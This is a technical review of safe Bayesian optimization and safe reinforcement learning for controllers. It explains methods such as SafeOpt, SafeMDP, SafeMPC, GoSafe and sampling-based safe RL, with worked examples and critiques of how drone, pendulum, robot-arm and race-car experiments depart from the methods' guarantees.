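Still, the new algorithm did better than SafeOpt with a guessed norm bound B. On a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found it. In another example, with B at five times the true norm, the learner could not certify any trial. In six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters, the learner had to adjust a controller after its environment changed. The new algorithm improved the controller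 in all six without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt often failed when B was small, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when B was large. The new algorithm also made 30 safe trials on a real Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm.

Some of the improvement comes from estimating separate norms for small regions around past trials. A tiny change in a controller's gain can destabilize a system, which abruptly lowers the controller's score. Much of the roughness that makes the overall norm large therefore lies in regions that a safe learner should never enter, and a local norm can leave it out.

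### Estimating the norm from dense, exact readings

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without random functions. They take exact readings on finer and finer grids and calculate, for each grid, the smallest norm of any function that passes through the readings. These norms rise towards the true one. If f is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory gives the form of the remaining gap:

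(smallest norm at spacing h)² ≈ c − c′ · h^b

The program fits c, c′ and b to the calculated norms and returns √c as its estimate. A second version fits the changes from one grid to the next and adds up all the remaining changes to estimate an upper bound.

For functions whose true norm the team could calculate, both versions came within 0.6 per cent of it. The paper states that the second version always gave an upper bound, but for sin(2πx) under the roughest kernel its result was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, so the method gives an estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. The team acknowledges this and compares the method to the normal approximation in statistics, which rests on an exact limit theorem but is only approximate for a finite sample.

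The method doesn't require knowing B, but it does require extra smoothness and a great deal of data. The tests used up to 513 readings for one parameter and 6,561 for two, all noise-free and spread over the whole domain, including any unsafe part, whereas the drone team made 30 noisy flights. The method does not yet cover the squared-exponential kernel.

This way of estimating the norm suits functions that a computer can evaluate. In one example, the function was a chemical reactor's controller, which was slow enough that engineers might want to replace it with a fast approximation. The estimated norm was 46, and error bounds based on this norm and 50 readings were correct at every point of a fine grid. For safe exploration, an engineer could estimate the norm from a simulation of the machine, but would then have to assume that the real machine's function is no rougher than the simulation's.

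### Noise with heavy tails

Even a correct norm does not help if the noise is larger than the formula assumes. Sensor errors can have heavy tails, with occasional very large values, and their size can depend on the setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* replaces the usual noise assumption with the assumption that the noise distribution can be sampled, but the norm must still be known.

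Before each trial, the program draws noise values and takes the largest as a bound on the real error. With the paper's settings and a single function, it draws 71 values at the first trial and 135 at the thirtieth. The multiplier combines B with the total size of all the bounds so far. However often the learner repeats a trial, the band there stays at least about as wide on each side as the noise bound, as it does with a fixed noise limit.

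The proof does not establish the safety theorem's 10 per cent limit for the whole run. It only limits the chance that each error exceeds its bound to 10 per cent per trial, and adding that up over 30 trials gives 300 per cent, which is not a useful limit. In practice the band is probably safer than this suggests, because each bound is the largest of at least 71 draws and slack in the other bounds can offset one large error.

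The new algorithm performed about as well as the standard one when the noise was well-behaved. When the noise was heavy-tailed and grew with the setting, only the standard algorithm made unsafe trials. However, it ran with an assumed noise scale of 0.00001, while the real noise had a standard deviation of up to about 0.22, more than 20,000 times larger. No noise scale is strictly valid for such heavy tails, but this one was so far off that the comparison is weak evidence of how a sensible choice would have performed. The new algorithm also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a violation.

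### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the same sampling idea to f itself and needs no norm bound. The engineer chooses basis functions and a distribution for their weights. In each round, the program draws many random functions, adjusts them to fit the readings, and uses their highest and lowest values at each trial as the band. Basis functions with jumps allow for discontinuous safety functions, which ordinary kernels handle badly.

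The number of random functions needed depends on how many of them determine the band's edges. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, a standard formula required 21,338 functions, though only 41 of them touched the edges. A newer method, which counts the functions that touch the edges after drawing them, needed only 674 functions for its band and gave tighter limits over most of the domain.

Instead of the norm bound, the method assumes that the true function, given the readings, is one more draw from the same distribution. This is a strong assumption even for a Bayesian. The paper acknowledges that its way of adjusting functions to the readings does not generally produce the Bayesian posterior, so even a correct prior would not guarantee that the assumption holds.

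The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, so at the paper's setting of 10 per cent, a run of 20 trials could contain two unsafe ones on average. In the experiments, there were no unsafe trials in 30 on a synthetic function and none in 20 on a Furuta pendulum. The synthetic function came from the same distribution that the learner used, and the paper leaves the effect of a wrong distribution to future work.

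### Accepting a set share of failures

The online conformal method of Zhang and colleagues drops all assumptions about f in return for a permitted share of unsafe trials. To adjust its multiplier, the learner keeps a running score Δ, which with a step size of 1 changes after each trial by

Δ ← Δ + e − a

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, and a is a target rate slightly below the permitted share of failures. The learner then sets β so that a Gaussian variable lies within β standard deviations of its mean with probability Δ. For example, Δ = 0.95 gives β = 1.96. If Δ is 1 or above, β is infinite, and if Δ is 0 or below, β is zero.

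Suppose the run has 100 trials, the engineer permits 10 per cent of them to be unsafe, and Δ starts at 0.95, so that the formula gives a = 0.09. After five safe trials β has fallen to 0.67, and after eleven it is zero. The learner then accepts any trial whose posterior mean is above the threshold, including trials that are almost as likely to be unsafe as safe under its own model. An unsafe trial then raises β to 1.5. After 30 safe trials, however, the score is so low that β stays close to zero even after two failures in a row. The learner therefore takes more risk after a series of safe trials, and it tends to use up the permitted failures.

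The theorem covers every permitted share above zero, but its proof works only if a is positive. With the settings above, the engineer must therefore permit at least 1.05 failures per run, or 3.5 per cent of a 30-trial run. A stricter limit could not work anyway, because without assumptions about f, the first trial outside the seed set may be unsafe.

When safety readings are noisy, the learner may mistake an unsafe trial for a safe one. A second version of the algorithm therefore requires a known bound on how often noise makes a reading much too high. It keeps the share of failures within the allowed limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither version limits how bad a failure can be.

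## Safe reinforcement learning: when actions change the state

A SafeOpt learner can go back to its seed after any trial, because every drone flight starts from the same position. A robot driving through unfamiliar terrain cannot do this, because each action determines where it will be when it chooses the next one. *Reinforcement learning* deals with such problems. The learner observes the system's *state*, such as a car's position and speed, and chooses an action, which moves the system to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the learner looks for one that earns a high total reward.

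Safety becomes harder when actions change the state, for two reasons. First, the whole trajectory has to be safe, including the states the robot passes through on its way to a measurement. Second, a state can be safe now but have no safe way out. For example, a car heading toward a wall ten metres away at 100 km/h has not hit anything yet, but no action will stop it in time.

The early work assumed that the robot's *dynamics*, the function from state and action to next state, were known, so the robot had to learn only where the hazards were. If the dynamics are also unknown, the confidence set contains dynamics functions, and the unanimity rule permits a policy only if its trajectory stays safe under every function in the set.

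### Returnability

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to a robot that moves between a finite number of states. The robot knows where each action leads, but not whether the result is safe. Under the paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, the robot visits a state only if the confidence band certifies it as safe, the robot can reach it from the current safe set, and the robot can return from it to that set through certified states.

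A small grid shows why the third condition matters. A rover can move between cells that share an edge. It can descend any height but climb at most 0.5 metres per move. The table gives each cell's height in metres.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: 0 | B: 0 | C: 0 |
| Centre | D: 0 | E: −1.0 | F: −0.6 |
| Bottom | G: 0 | H: 0 | I: −0.3 |

The six flat cells form the seed set. A learner that checks only whether the next move is safe may drive from B down into E. The steps from E back up to B, D and H are one metre high, and the step from F up to C is 0.6 metres. The only way out of E is through F and then I to H.

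The *returnability operator* finds such routes. It takes a set S of states from which the robot can already get home, and adds every state with a certified move into S:

Ret(S) = S ∪ { s : some certified action leads from s into S }

The operator, applied repeatedly to the flat cells, adds I the first time, F the second and E the third. If the learner has not yet certified the climb from F to I, the operator stops after adding I. The rover may then visit I but must stay out of E and F, even though driving into them is safe. A measurement at I may give the learner enough information about the height of F to certify the climb, and both cells then become available at once.

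Among the states that meet all three conditions, SafeMDP picks the possible expander with the greatest uncertainty, and the robot drives there by the shortest safe path. If the norm bound and Lipschitz constant are correct, with probability at least 1 − δ the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores, up to an accuracy of ε, everything it could safely reach and return from.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in a simulation based on a height map of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The real rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and stayed out of the crater. A version without the returnability condition never attempted a steep climb, but it soon got stuck. A version that checked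 for a way back but ignored the slopes drove across the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

Two choices weaken the test as evidence for the guarantee. The team had to tune the kernel settings to get both safety and good exploration, which nobody could do on unseen terrain. They also set β to 2 in a formula that uses its square root, so the band extended only about 1.4 posterior standard deviations on each side of the mean. They explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the rover too cautious, so they aim for safety in each iteration.

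Real rovers can also skid, so a move may not end where intended. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* handles this randomness by requiring a way in that cannot accidentally leave the safe states and a way back that is guaranteed whatever the outcome of each move. If a rover driving from A to B might slide down into E, and the climb out of E is not certified, the method forbids the move from A to B. It assumes that the robot knows the probability of each outcome.

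### Continuous motion among unknown hazards

A car moves continuously, and a fine grid over its positions, speeds and headings would be enormous. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) replaces the grid with optimal control. The method assumes known dynamics and an unknown safety function, for example one that depends on the positions of obstacles. Before each measurement, it computes a path to the measuring point and a path back to a known safe set, and requires the safety function's lower confidence bound to stay above the threshold along both.

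They also improved the bound on the number of measurements, which for SafeOpt grows with the number of reachable trials. Their robot may measure at any certified point where the confidence interval is at least ε wide. Each measurement provides a minimum amount of information about the safety function, and the maximum information gain γ limits the total, so the robot eventually runs out of such points. In the earlier example, the new bound is about 1,150 times β²γ, compared with 116,000 times β²γ for SafeOpt, however many points the robot could visit.

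The rule also suits a moving robot better than those of SafeOpt and SafeMDP, which always choose the most uncertain candidate, even though it may be on the far side of the map. Under this rule, the robot can take any sufficiently informative measurement along its way. SageMPC, the practical algorithm, explores only where its goal requires it and plans a new route after each measurement. It was demonstrated in simulation with a model of a car.

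### Unknown dynamics: a condition on one step

If the dynamics are unknown, the robot cannot compute an exact way back. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) avoids predicting the whole return trip by using a *Lyapunov function*, a function V of the state that is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl's surface above its lowest point. A mechanical system's energy is often a good candidate. If a policy lowers V in one step from every state other than the target where V is at most c, the system can never leave that region and eventually reaches the target, so a condition on single steps guarantees safety for all time.

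The learner models the dynamics with a GP, so it knows the next state only to within a confidence band. If V has Lipschitz constant L, the highest plausible value of V after one step is

V(μ) + L · βσ

where μ is the predicted next state and σ its uncertainty. The learner checks that this upper bound is below the current value of V, with an extra margin because it can check only finitely many states. It then takes the largest c for which every state in the region passes.

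For example, let the state s be a machine's deviation from its target, with V(s) = |s|. The model predicts that the policy reduces any deviation to 0.6 times its size in one step. The prediction error is at most 0.1 where |s| ≤ 1 and at most 0.5 further out, where nobody has measured. A deviation of 0.8 becomes at most 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.58, so it is certain to shrink. Just beyond 1, the deviation could grow to about 1.1, so the certified region ends at 1. Below 0.25, the bound guarantees only that the deviation stays below 0.25, not that it shrinks. Certifying convergence to the target would require a more accurate model near it.

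Within the certified region, the learner may try actions that its policy would not choose. It can take any action after which the highest plausible value of V is at most c, because the system will still be in the region and the current policy can bring it back. The current policy therefore serves as the *backup policy*, a controller that keeps the system safe whenever exploration has to stop. Measurements near the edge of the region reduce the uncertainty beyond it, so the region grows. If a policy update shrinks the region, the learner can go back to the old policy.

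Berkenkamp and colleagues used this method to train a small neural network to balance a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. But they fixed the multiplier at 2, which they describe as a high-probability condition for each state separately, so the theorem's joint guarantee did not apply to the run. The method also needs a suitable Lyapunov function, and the number of states to check grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

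### Predicting several steps ahead

A car changing lanes needs a plan of several steps, some of which may take it further from its target. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, an algorithm that plans such manoeuvres with *model predictive control*. In this method, a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from the new state. SafeMPC starts with a backup controller that keeps the system inside a known safe region. In the driving example, this controller could keep the car in the middle of the lane at low speed.

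At every step, SafeMPC searches for a plan of T actions under which all plausible trajectories obey the constraints and end in the safe region. If it finds one, it takes the first action. If it finds none at the next step, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The system therefore always has a certified plan for returning to the safe region, and induction over the steps proves that it stays safe.

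To check a plan, SafeMPC calculates a set that contains every plausible next state, then a set that contains every state plausible after that, and so on. It uses ellipsoids, because a computer can easily stretch them, add them and compare them with straight boundaries. The sets swell for several reasons:

- The dynamics stretch differences between states, so uncertainty about the current state can become larger uncertainty about the next one.
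- Each step adds the confidence band βσ, which is wide where the learner has few data.
- SafeMPC approximates the known part of the dynamics by a straight line and treats the unknown part as constant across each ellipsoid. The allowances for these simplifications grow with the ellipsoid's size.

SafeMPC also lets the model's error vary from step to step in any way within the band. The real system has one fixed dynamics function, so the ellipsoids account for many combinations of errors that could never happen.

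Suppose the machine from the Lyapunov example is unstable and, without correction, multiplies any deviation by 1.2 per step. If the model error is at most 0.1, a set that extends e on each side of its centre extends 1.2e + 0.1 after the next step. If the plan includes feedback, so that later actions respond to observed deviations, the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

| Steps ahead | Extent with fixed actions | Extent with feedback |
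|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

If the safe region extends 0.5 on each side of the target, no plan with fixed actions can be longer than three steps, even one aimed exactly at the target. With feedback, the extent of the uncertainty never exceeds 0.25. Koller and colleagues include feedback for this reason, but feedback cannot shrink the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing data.

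In their simulations of an inverted pendulum, a one-step plan let the learner go only one step outside the safe region, so it soon stopped gaining new information. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was at first too large to fit in the safe region unless the actions were very cautious. Longer plans became more useful once the learner had gathered data, so they suggest lengthening the horizon during the run. These experiments also used a fixed multiplier of 2.

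An extended version, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019), offers a second way to calculate the ellipsoids. This method uses the slope of the GP's mean instead of treating the unknown part as constant, which can make the sets smaller. Unlike the first, it doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the unknown function.

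*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues, 2026) goes back to a condition on one step, using a Lyapunov condition to avoid this swelling. It assumes only that the engineer knows a linear approximation of the process. When no action satisfies the condition, the controller may relax it at a penalty, but the safety theorem does not cover those steps.

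They also measured how often the model's nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the truth in a simple simulated system. With squared-exponential-type kernels, the intervals contained it only about 34 per cent of the time, although the predictions were fairly accurate. With a Matérn kernel, the predictions were worse but coverage rose to 74.5 per cent. Tonini and colleagues propose widening the intervals until they cover 95 per cent of a separate test set. This corrects average coverage, but the safety proof requires the intervals to contain the truth at every state the system visits, including states unlike the test data.

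### Limits on every state and limits on the average

Like SafeOpt, SafeMPC guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system violates no constraint during its entire operation. Much of reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step has a cost, and the expected total cost of an *episode*, a run of fixed length from a starting state, must not exceed a limit d.

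Suppose the limit on expected cost is d = 5. One policy incurs a cost of exactly 5 in every episode, while another incurs no cost in 95 per cent of episodes and a cost of 100 in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 5, so both are acceptable, even if a cost of 100 means a wrecked car. Koller and colleagues object in their 2019 paper that this definition allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations.

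An engineer can limit this problem through the choice of costs. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a total cost of at least 100 to 5/100, or 5 per cent. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step a cost of 0, the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is at most d. This limit applies to each episode separately, so with d = 0.05 every episode can carry a 5 per cent risk, and the risk over the whole run can be higher. Limits on average cost are still popular because they suit systems with random disturbances, where perhaps no policy can keep every trajectory safe, and because they work with standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

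### From the worst case to a sample of possible worlds

With an expected-cost limit, the unanimity rule permits a policy π only if

J(π, g) ≤ d for every dynamics function g in the confidence set

where J(π, g) is the expected total cost of an episode with policy π under dynamics g. Finding the worst g means searching over infinitely many functions, each of which affects the cost through a whole trajectory. This is generally intractable.

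*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how two recent methods deal with this. ActSafe (Yarden As and colleagues, 2025) explores for several episodes without trying to earn rewards, then switches to the best policy it can certify. Its theory uses the worst case over the confidence set, but its implementation replaces that with a heuristic and so loses the guarantee. *Safe exploration via policy priors* (Manuel Wendl and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing safe policy. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain, and a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states. Its total loss compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but the size of the bonus needs careful tuning.

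Vignola and colleagues replace the infinite set with a finite sample. Before learning starts, their algorithm draws M random dynamics functions from the GP prior. In each episode, it does the following:

1. Clip every sampled function so that it lies inside the current confidence band.
2. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets a slightly stricter cost limit, d − Δ, under all M functions. The policy must also visit states uncertain enough to be informative.
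3. Run the policy on the real system and update the model.

The learner stops exploring when no policy within the cost limits is informative enough. It then returns the policy within those limits that has the highest predicted reward.

The true dynamics function is almost certainly not among the samples. But a draw can still come close to it at every point, and the proof needs only one draw within a distance ζ. The stricter limit makes up for the difference:

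Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C / R

Here n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the highest possible cost of one step, and R the standard deviation of the random disturbance. Replacing the true dynamics by the close sample changes the probabilities of the next state by at most ζ√n/R. Each change can alter the remaining cost by at most T · C, and there are T steps. So if a policy's expected cost under the close sample is at most d − Δ, its expected cost on the real system is at most d.

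The confidence band may not contain the true function, or none of the M samples may be close to it. Each failure has probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the learner runs meets the expected-cost limit. As long as the band contains the true function, clipping a sample to the band never moves it farther from that function. More data therefore make the samples less extreme, which allows policies with higher reward.

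Vignola and colleagues treat the true dynamics as fixed, so they do not have to assume that they are another random draw. They do need a correct norm bound B for each state variable and, in place of the seed set, at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under every function in the initial band.

### How many samples the guarantee needs

The number M follows from the chance that one random draw lands close to the truth. For a single state variable, this chance is at least

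p = exp(−B²/2 − φ)

The *small-ball exponent* φ describes how rarely a draw stays within ζ of zero everywhere, which happens with probability e^(−φ). The term B²/2 is the price of being close to a function with norm B instead of zero. With n state variables, the draw has to be close in all of them at once, so the chance is pⁿ. All M draws miss with probability (1 − pⁿ)^M, and requiring this to be at most δ gives

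M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − pⁿ)

Take B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05. Then p = e⁻⁵, or 0.67 per cent.

| State variables | Chance that one draw is close | Samples required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 444 |
| 2 | 0.000045 | about 66,000 |
| 4 | 0.000000002 | about 1.45 billion |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because φ = 3 corresponds to a fairly large ζ. The cost limit only matters if d is below T · C, the highest possible total, and Δ must be smaller than d, so ζ must be below R/(√n · T). For an episode of 50 steps, R = 0.1 and one state variable, that bound is 0.002. If the prior standard deviation is 1, the probability that a draw is that close to zero at even a single point is only 0.16 per cent, so φ is at least 6.4 and M at least about 13,900. For four state variables, the same calculation gives more than 10¹⁶ samples.

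Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their GP experiments. For a pendulum, which has two state variables (angle and speed), the formula with the values in the table guarantees only a 0.14 per cent probability that 30 draws include a close sample. They acknowledge that the required number can be large, but call it a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

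### The pendulum and the cart-pole

The team tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor swings up a pendulum and balances it, and the cost is the pendulum's speed. In the other, a moving cart swings up and balances a pole attached to it, and the cost is the cart's distance from the centre. The learner had data from earlier runs for the cart-pole but not for the pendulum. A comparison method used the same planner but applied the cost limit only to the GP's mean prediction.

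Over five random seeds, the sampling method stayed within the limit in every episode of both tasks and earned nearly optimal rewards. The method that used only the mean prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. A planner that uses a single model can select a policy that appears to stay within the limit only because the model is wrong, and requiring agreement among 30 models makes this less likely. On the pendulum, the sampling method also found a good policy sooner than ActSafe because it didn't spend its first episodes only on exploration.

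The main experiments departed from the theory in ways besides the number of samples. The team drew a fresh random prediction at each step instead of following one sampled function throughout, because this is faster and matches ActSafe. The planner treated the cost limits as penalties, so it could in principle choose a policy that broke them. The team also estimated each policy's expected cost from only five test trajectories.

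They checked the first departure from the theorem by comparing three ways of sampling. Neither fixed functions from the prior, as in the theorem, nor fresh predictions led to violations in either task. Drawing new functions from the posterior in each episode led to small violations on the cart-pole. The reported average and spread match what would result if only one seed exceeded the limit of 1.5, by about 0.13. All three methods reached similar final rewards, so the shortcut does not explain the good results on these tasks.

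### Neural ensembles

GPs become slow with large data sets because their computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues use an *ensemble*, several neural networks trained to predict the same system. They treat each network as one sampled dynamics function and require the policy to meet the cost limit under all of them. The networks' disagreement about the next state replaces σ, so the rule for informative policies still applies.

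The paper states that the guarantee does not carry over. No one has shown that the networks come from a distribution in which a draw is likely to be close to the truth, so no number of them is known to be enough. The experiments used five. If each network independently had a 50 per cent chance of predicting a given danger, all five would miss it about 3 per cent of the time. But the networks learn largely from the same data, and if those data contain no sign of the danger, all five may miss it. The learner also has to estimate the costs with neural networks, which adds another source of error.

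The team therefore trained the ensemble on recorded data before letting it act. They ran each simulated benchmark experiment 25 times, with five online runs from each of five initial models. The ensemble method stayed within the cost limits in every episode and achieved higher reward than the policy-priors method of Wendl and colleagues. A standard algorithm without a safety margin broke the limits in some tasks. The team also tried the ensemble on a physical model race car. In all of these tests, the limits apply to the average cost of an episode. Vignola and colleagues leave two problems for future work: giving high-probability guarantees for every state in complex systems, and learning without resetting the system after each episode.

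## What happened on robots and other hardware

Researchers can run a safe learning algorithm 10,000 times in simulation and count the failures, but hardware teams usually report one to three runs, with settings that the safety theorems do not cover. Most of those runs improved the machine without an unsafe trial, though it is unclear how much evidence of safety so few runs provide.

### Current practice

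Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimization tuned a controller directly on hardware. Of these, 57 used the ordinary method with no safety rule or other extension. In ten, the optimizer learned constraints but could violate them during tuning, and 16 used safe exploration. The 16 leave out a study of car steering with LoSBO that is described in the review. They conclude that published methods are more advanced than those used outside laboratories.

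Most of the safe studies use SafeOpt or a variant of it, with a fixed multiplier of 2 or 3. The usual kernel is the Matérn kernel from the drone example, with short length scales. Many teams set the kernel by hand before the run and keep it fixed. Stenger and colleagues write that fixed multipliers often invalidate the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They add that it is not always clear how to choose kernel settings when the function is truly unknown.

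A good reason to keep the kernel fixed is that a learner that re-estimates the length scale uses only data it selected from the region it has already classified as safe. If the function happens to be flat there, the estimated length scale will be too long, and the learner will take its longest steps just before the function falls.

### Three machines

Berkenkamp and colleagues were the first to use safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot, tuning the gains of the drone in the opening example. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) stabilized a Furuta pendulum. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) tuned a seven-joint Franka robot arm to follow a path close to a wall.

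| Machine and method | Tuned parameters | Multiplier and kernel | Trials | Unsafe trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, SafeOpt | 2 | 2; Matérn, length scale 0.05 | 30 | 0 | Faster, smoother flight than at the start |
| Pendulum, GoSafe | 2 | 3; Matérn, length scale 0.01 | 120, then a global search | 0 | Slightly better than SafeOpt's best |
| Pendulum, constrained expected improvement | 2 | Matérn, length scale 0.1 | 28 and 18 in two runs | 10 and 7 | Similar to GoSafe's |
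| Arm, GoSafeOpt | 3 | Fixed; kernel set in simulation, then adjusted on the arm | 3 runs of 50 | 0 | Better tracking than the manufacturer's settings |
| Arm, SafeOptSwarm | 3 | – | 3 runs of 50 | 0 | Worse than GoSafeOpt |

Constrained expected improvement favours trials likely both to beat the best result so far and to satisfy the constraint, but it does not exclude risky ones. SafeOptSwarm is a version of SafeOpt that searches with a swarm of moving points instead of a fixed grid.

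The pendulum comparison is a little unfair to the constrained optimizer. Baumann and colleagues gave it a length scale ten times longer than GoSafe's so that it would explore faster, but generalizing further from the data also leads to more overconfident mistakes. It is also unclear what multiplier GoSafe used for its confidence band. The paper sets β to 3 but multiplies the standard deviation by the square root of β, so a literal reading gives a band of only 1.7 standard deviations on each side.

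### A drone crash with the wrong safety function

Berkenkamp and colleagues set the drone's safety threshold slightly below the performance of the starting gains. At exactly that level, the learner could not have certified any neighbouring gains as safe. The first three flights used gains close to the starting ones. The learner then sampled the safe region more coarsely to enlarge it, and finally tested finer differences near the best gains.

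The same team later used SafeOpt-MC to tune a nonlinear controller on the same model of drone. The two tuned parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone moves toward its target, and a damping ratio. At first the team defined safety by the tracking error alone. Short time constants give good tracking in theory, but they also amplify measurement noise, and in one experiment the algorithm eventually tried a setting that caused a serious crash.

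The tracking error gave little warning that the drone would lose control, because it can remain low as the controller becomes more aggressive and then rise abruptly when control is lost. Such a jump violates the assumption that nearby controller settings have similar scores. A wider confidence band would have slowed the search's approach to the unstable settings, but measurements at safe settings contain almost no information about the sudden drop in score.

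The team then added a second safety function, which limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second. Rotation speed rises as the drone begins to oscillate, so it gave the learner early warning of danger. The learner stopped expanding towards short time constants and found a better controller by increasing the damping instead. With similar limits, the drone learned to fly a circle of one metre radius at 1 metre per second. Using those data, the learner then found safe settings for speeds up to 1.8 metres per second. At higher speeds, the drone could not meet the limit on tracking error.

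This crash illustrates that the theorem's guarantee covers only the quantity the engineer specifies. The team wanted a guarantee about crashes, but the theorem would have covered only tracking error, even if that error had satisfied every assumption.

### How a backup controller reaches new safe regions

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe strip because it treats each trial as a single step: it picks the gains and waits for the score. But a trial on a robot lasts several seconds, and a computer can watch it and intervene. GoSafe uses this to test gains that it cannot certify in advance. It works in three stages:

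1. Run SafeOpt from the robot's usual starting position.
2. Try safe controllers from other starting states, to learn which controller can recover from which state.
3. Try gains outside the certified region. If the robot approaches the edge of the states from which a backup is known to work, switch to that backup.

If a trial in the third stage ends without a switch, the new gains were safe. SafeOpt then uses them as a new seed and explores the region around them.

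On the pendulum, the pole and the rotating arm each had to stay within 90 degrees of their targets. Baumann and colleagues spent 20 trials on the first stage and 100 on the second. In the third stage, the backup took over in most trials, but the learner eventually found a second safe region that SafeOpt could not have reached. The pole never fell. The best controller in the second region was only slightly better than the best one in the first, despite the many extra trials.

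The second stage is demanding because the learner has to explore states as well as gains. According to Sukhija and colleagues, this makes GoSafe impractical for systems with more than about three state variables. The arm had six, the position and velocity of its tip in each of three directions.

GoSafeOpt avoids this stage by collecting backups during ordinary safe trials. If a controller completes a safe run, it is a valid backup for every state it passed through, because the rest of that run was safe. It doesn't matter how the robot reaches such a state later.

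During a risky trial, the robot will rarely pass through exactly the same states. The computer therefore lets the trial continue only if it has stored some controller a and state x_s for which

l(a) ≥ L_x · ( ‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ )

Here x is the current state, and l(a) is the lower confidence bound on the smallest safety margin during a full run with a. The constant L_x limits how fast that margin can change with the state, and Ξ is the farthest the state can move between two measurements.

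Suppose, ignoring velocity, that a stored controller keeps the arm at least 6 centimetres from the wall, L_x is 2, and the arm moves at most Ξ = 1 centimetre between measurements. The trial may continue while the arm is within 2 centimetres of a stored state, since 2 · (2 + 1) = 6. If the next measurement finds the arm 2.5 centimetres from that state, the backup takes over with a margin of at least 6 − 2 · 2.5 = 1 centimetre. Allowing for Ξ ensures that this margin is never negative at the switch.

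The backup still needs a confidence set, because l(a) comes from one. The engineer must also know two more constants, and Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on movement can be hard to estimate. The method requires a safety limit that applies at each moment, such as a distance to a wall. It cannot enforce a limit on a total, such as accumulated wear, because the parts of a trial before and after the switch could each be acceptable and still add up to too much.

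On the arm, the three parameters scaled the controller's stiffness in three directions, with 1 as the manufacturer's value and 1.2 as the maximum. The learner started at 0.6 in all three directions and ended at 1.2 in two of them, so better settings may lie beyond the permitted range. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the arm had separate safe regions, so GoSafeOpt may have beaten SafeOptSwarm by jumping ahead to a part of the same region that SafeOptSwarm would have reached later.

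### Cars and legged robots

In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues used safe Bayesian optimization to bring an autonomous race car close to its handling limit. According to Stenger and colleagues, the race car team used the common recipe of a multiplier of 2 and a Matérn kernel with short length scales, and reported safety violations caused by wrong kernel settings. This is the clearest hardware counterpart to the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, in which a length scale that was too long led to unsafe trials. It also shows that a kernel that worked on a drone may not work on a car.

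In 2023, Widmer and colleagues used safe exploration to tune a model predictive controller on a legged robot. They let the best settings depend on operating conditions, called contexts, and the learner computed the safe set only for the current conditions. They too fixed the kernel settings in advance.

Menn and colleagues used LoSBO to tune a car's steering controller in 2024. This kind of tuning lets a manufacturer recalibrate the controller for a new vehicle with less time and expertise. Stenger and colleagues suggest using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis to estimate the Lipschitz constant that LoSBO needs, though they note that finding an upper bound is not trivial.

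The review's safe-exploration studies from 2025 tuned miniature race cars, precision motion systems for the semiconductor industry, and a permanent-magnet motor. The semiconductor study, like a 2024 drone study, also allowed for a system that changes over time. SafeOpt, by contrast, assumes a fixed function and never removes a setting from its safe set, so a setting it certified on a new motor may stay in the set after wear has made it unsafe.

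The most complex of these machines is the remote-controlled race car in Vignola and colleagues (2026). Their policy received 45 numbers at each step and chose an action 60 times per second. They tested their neural ensemble, which has no guarantee, with three random seeds. The limit applied to the average cost of an episode, so even always meeting it would not show how often individual episodes exceed it.

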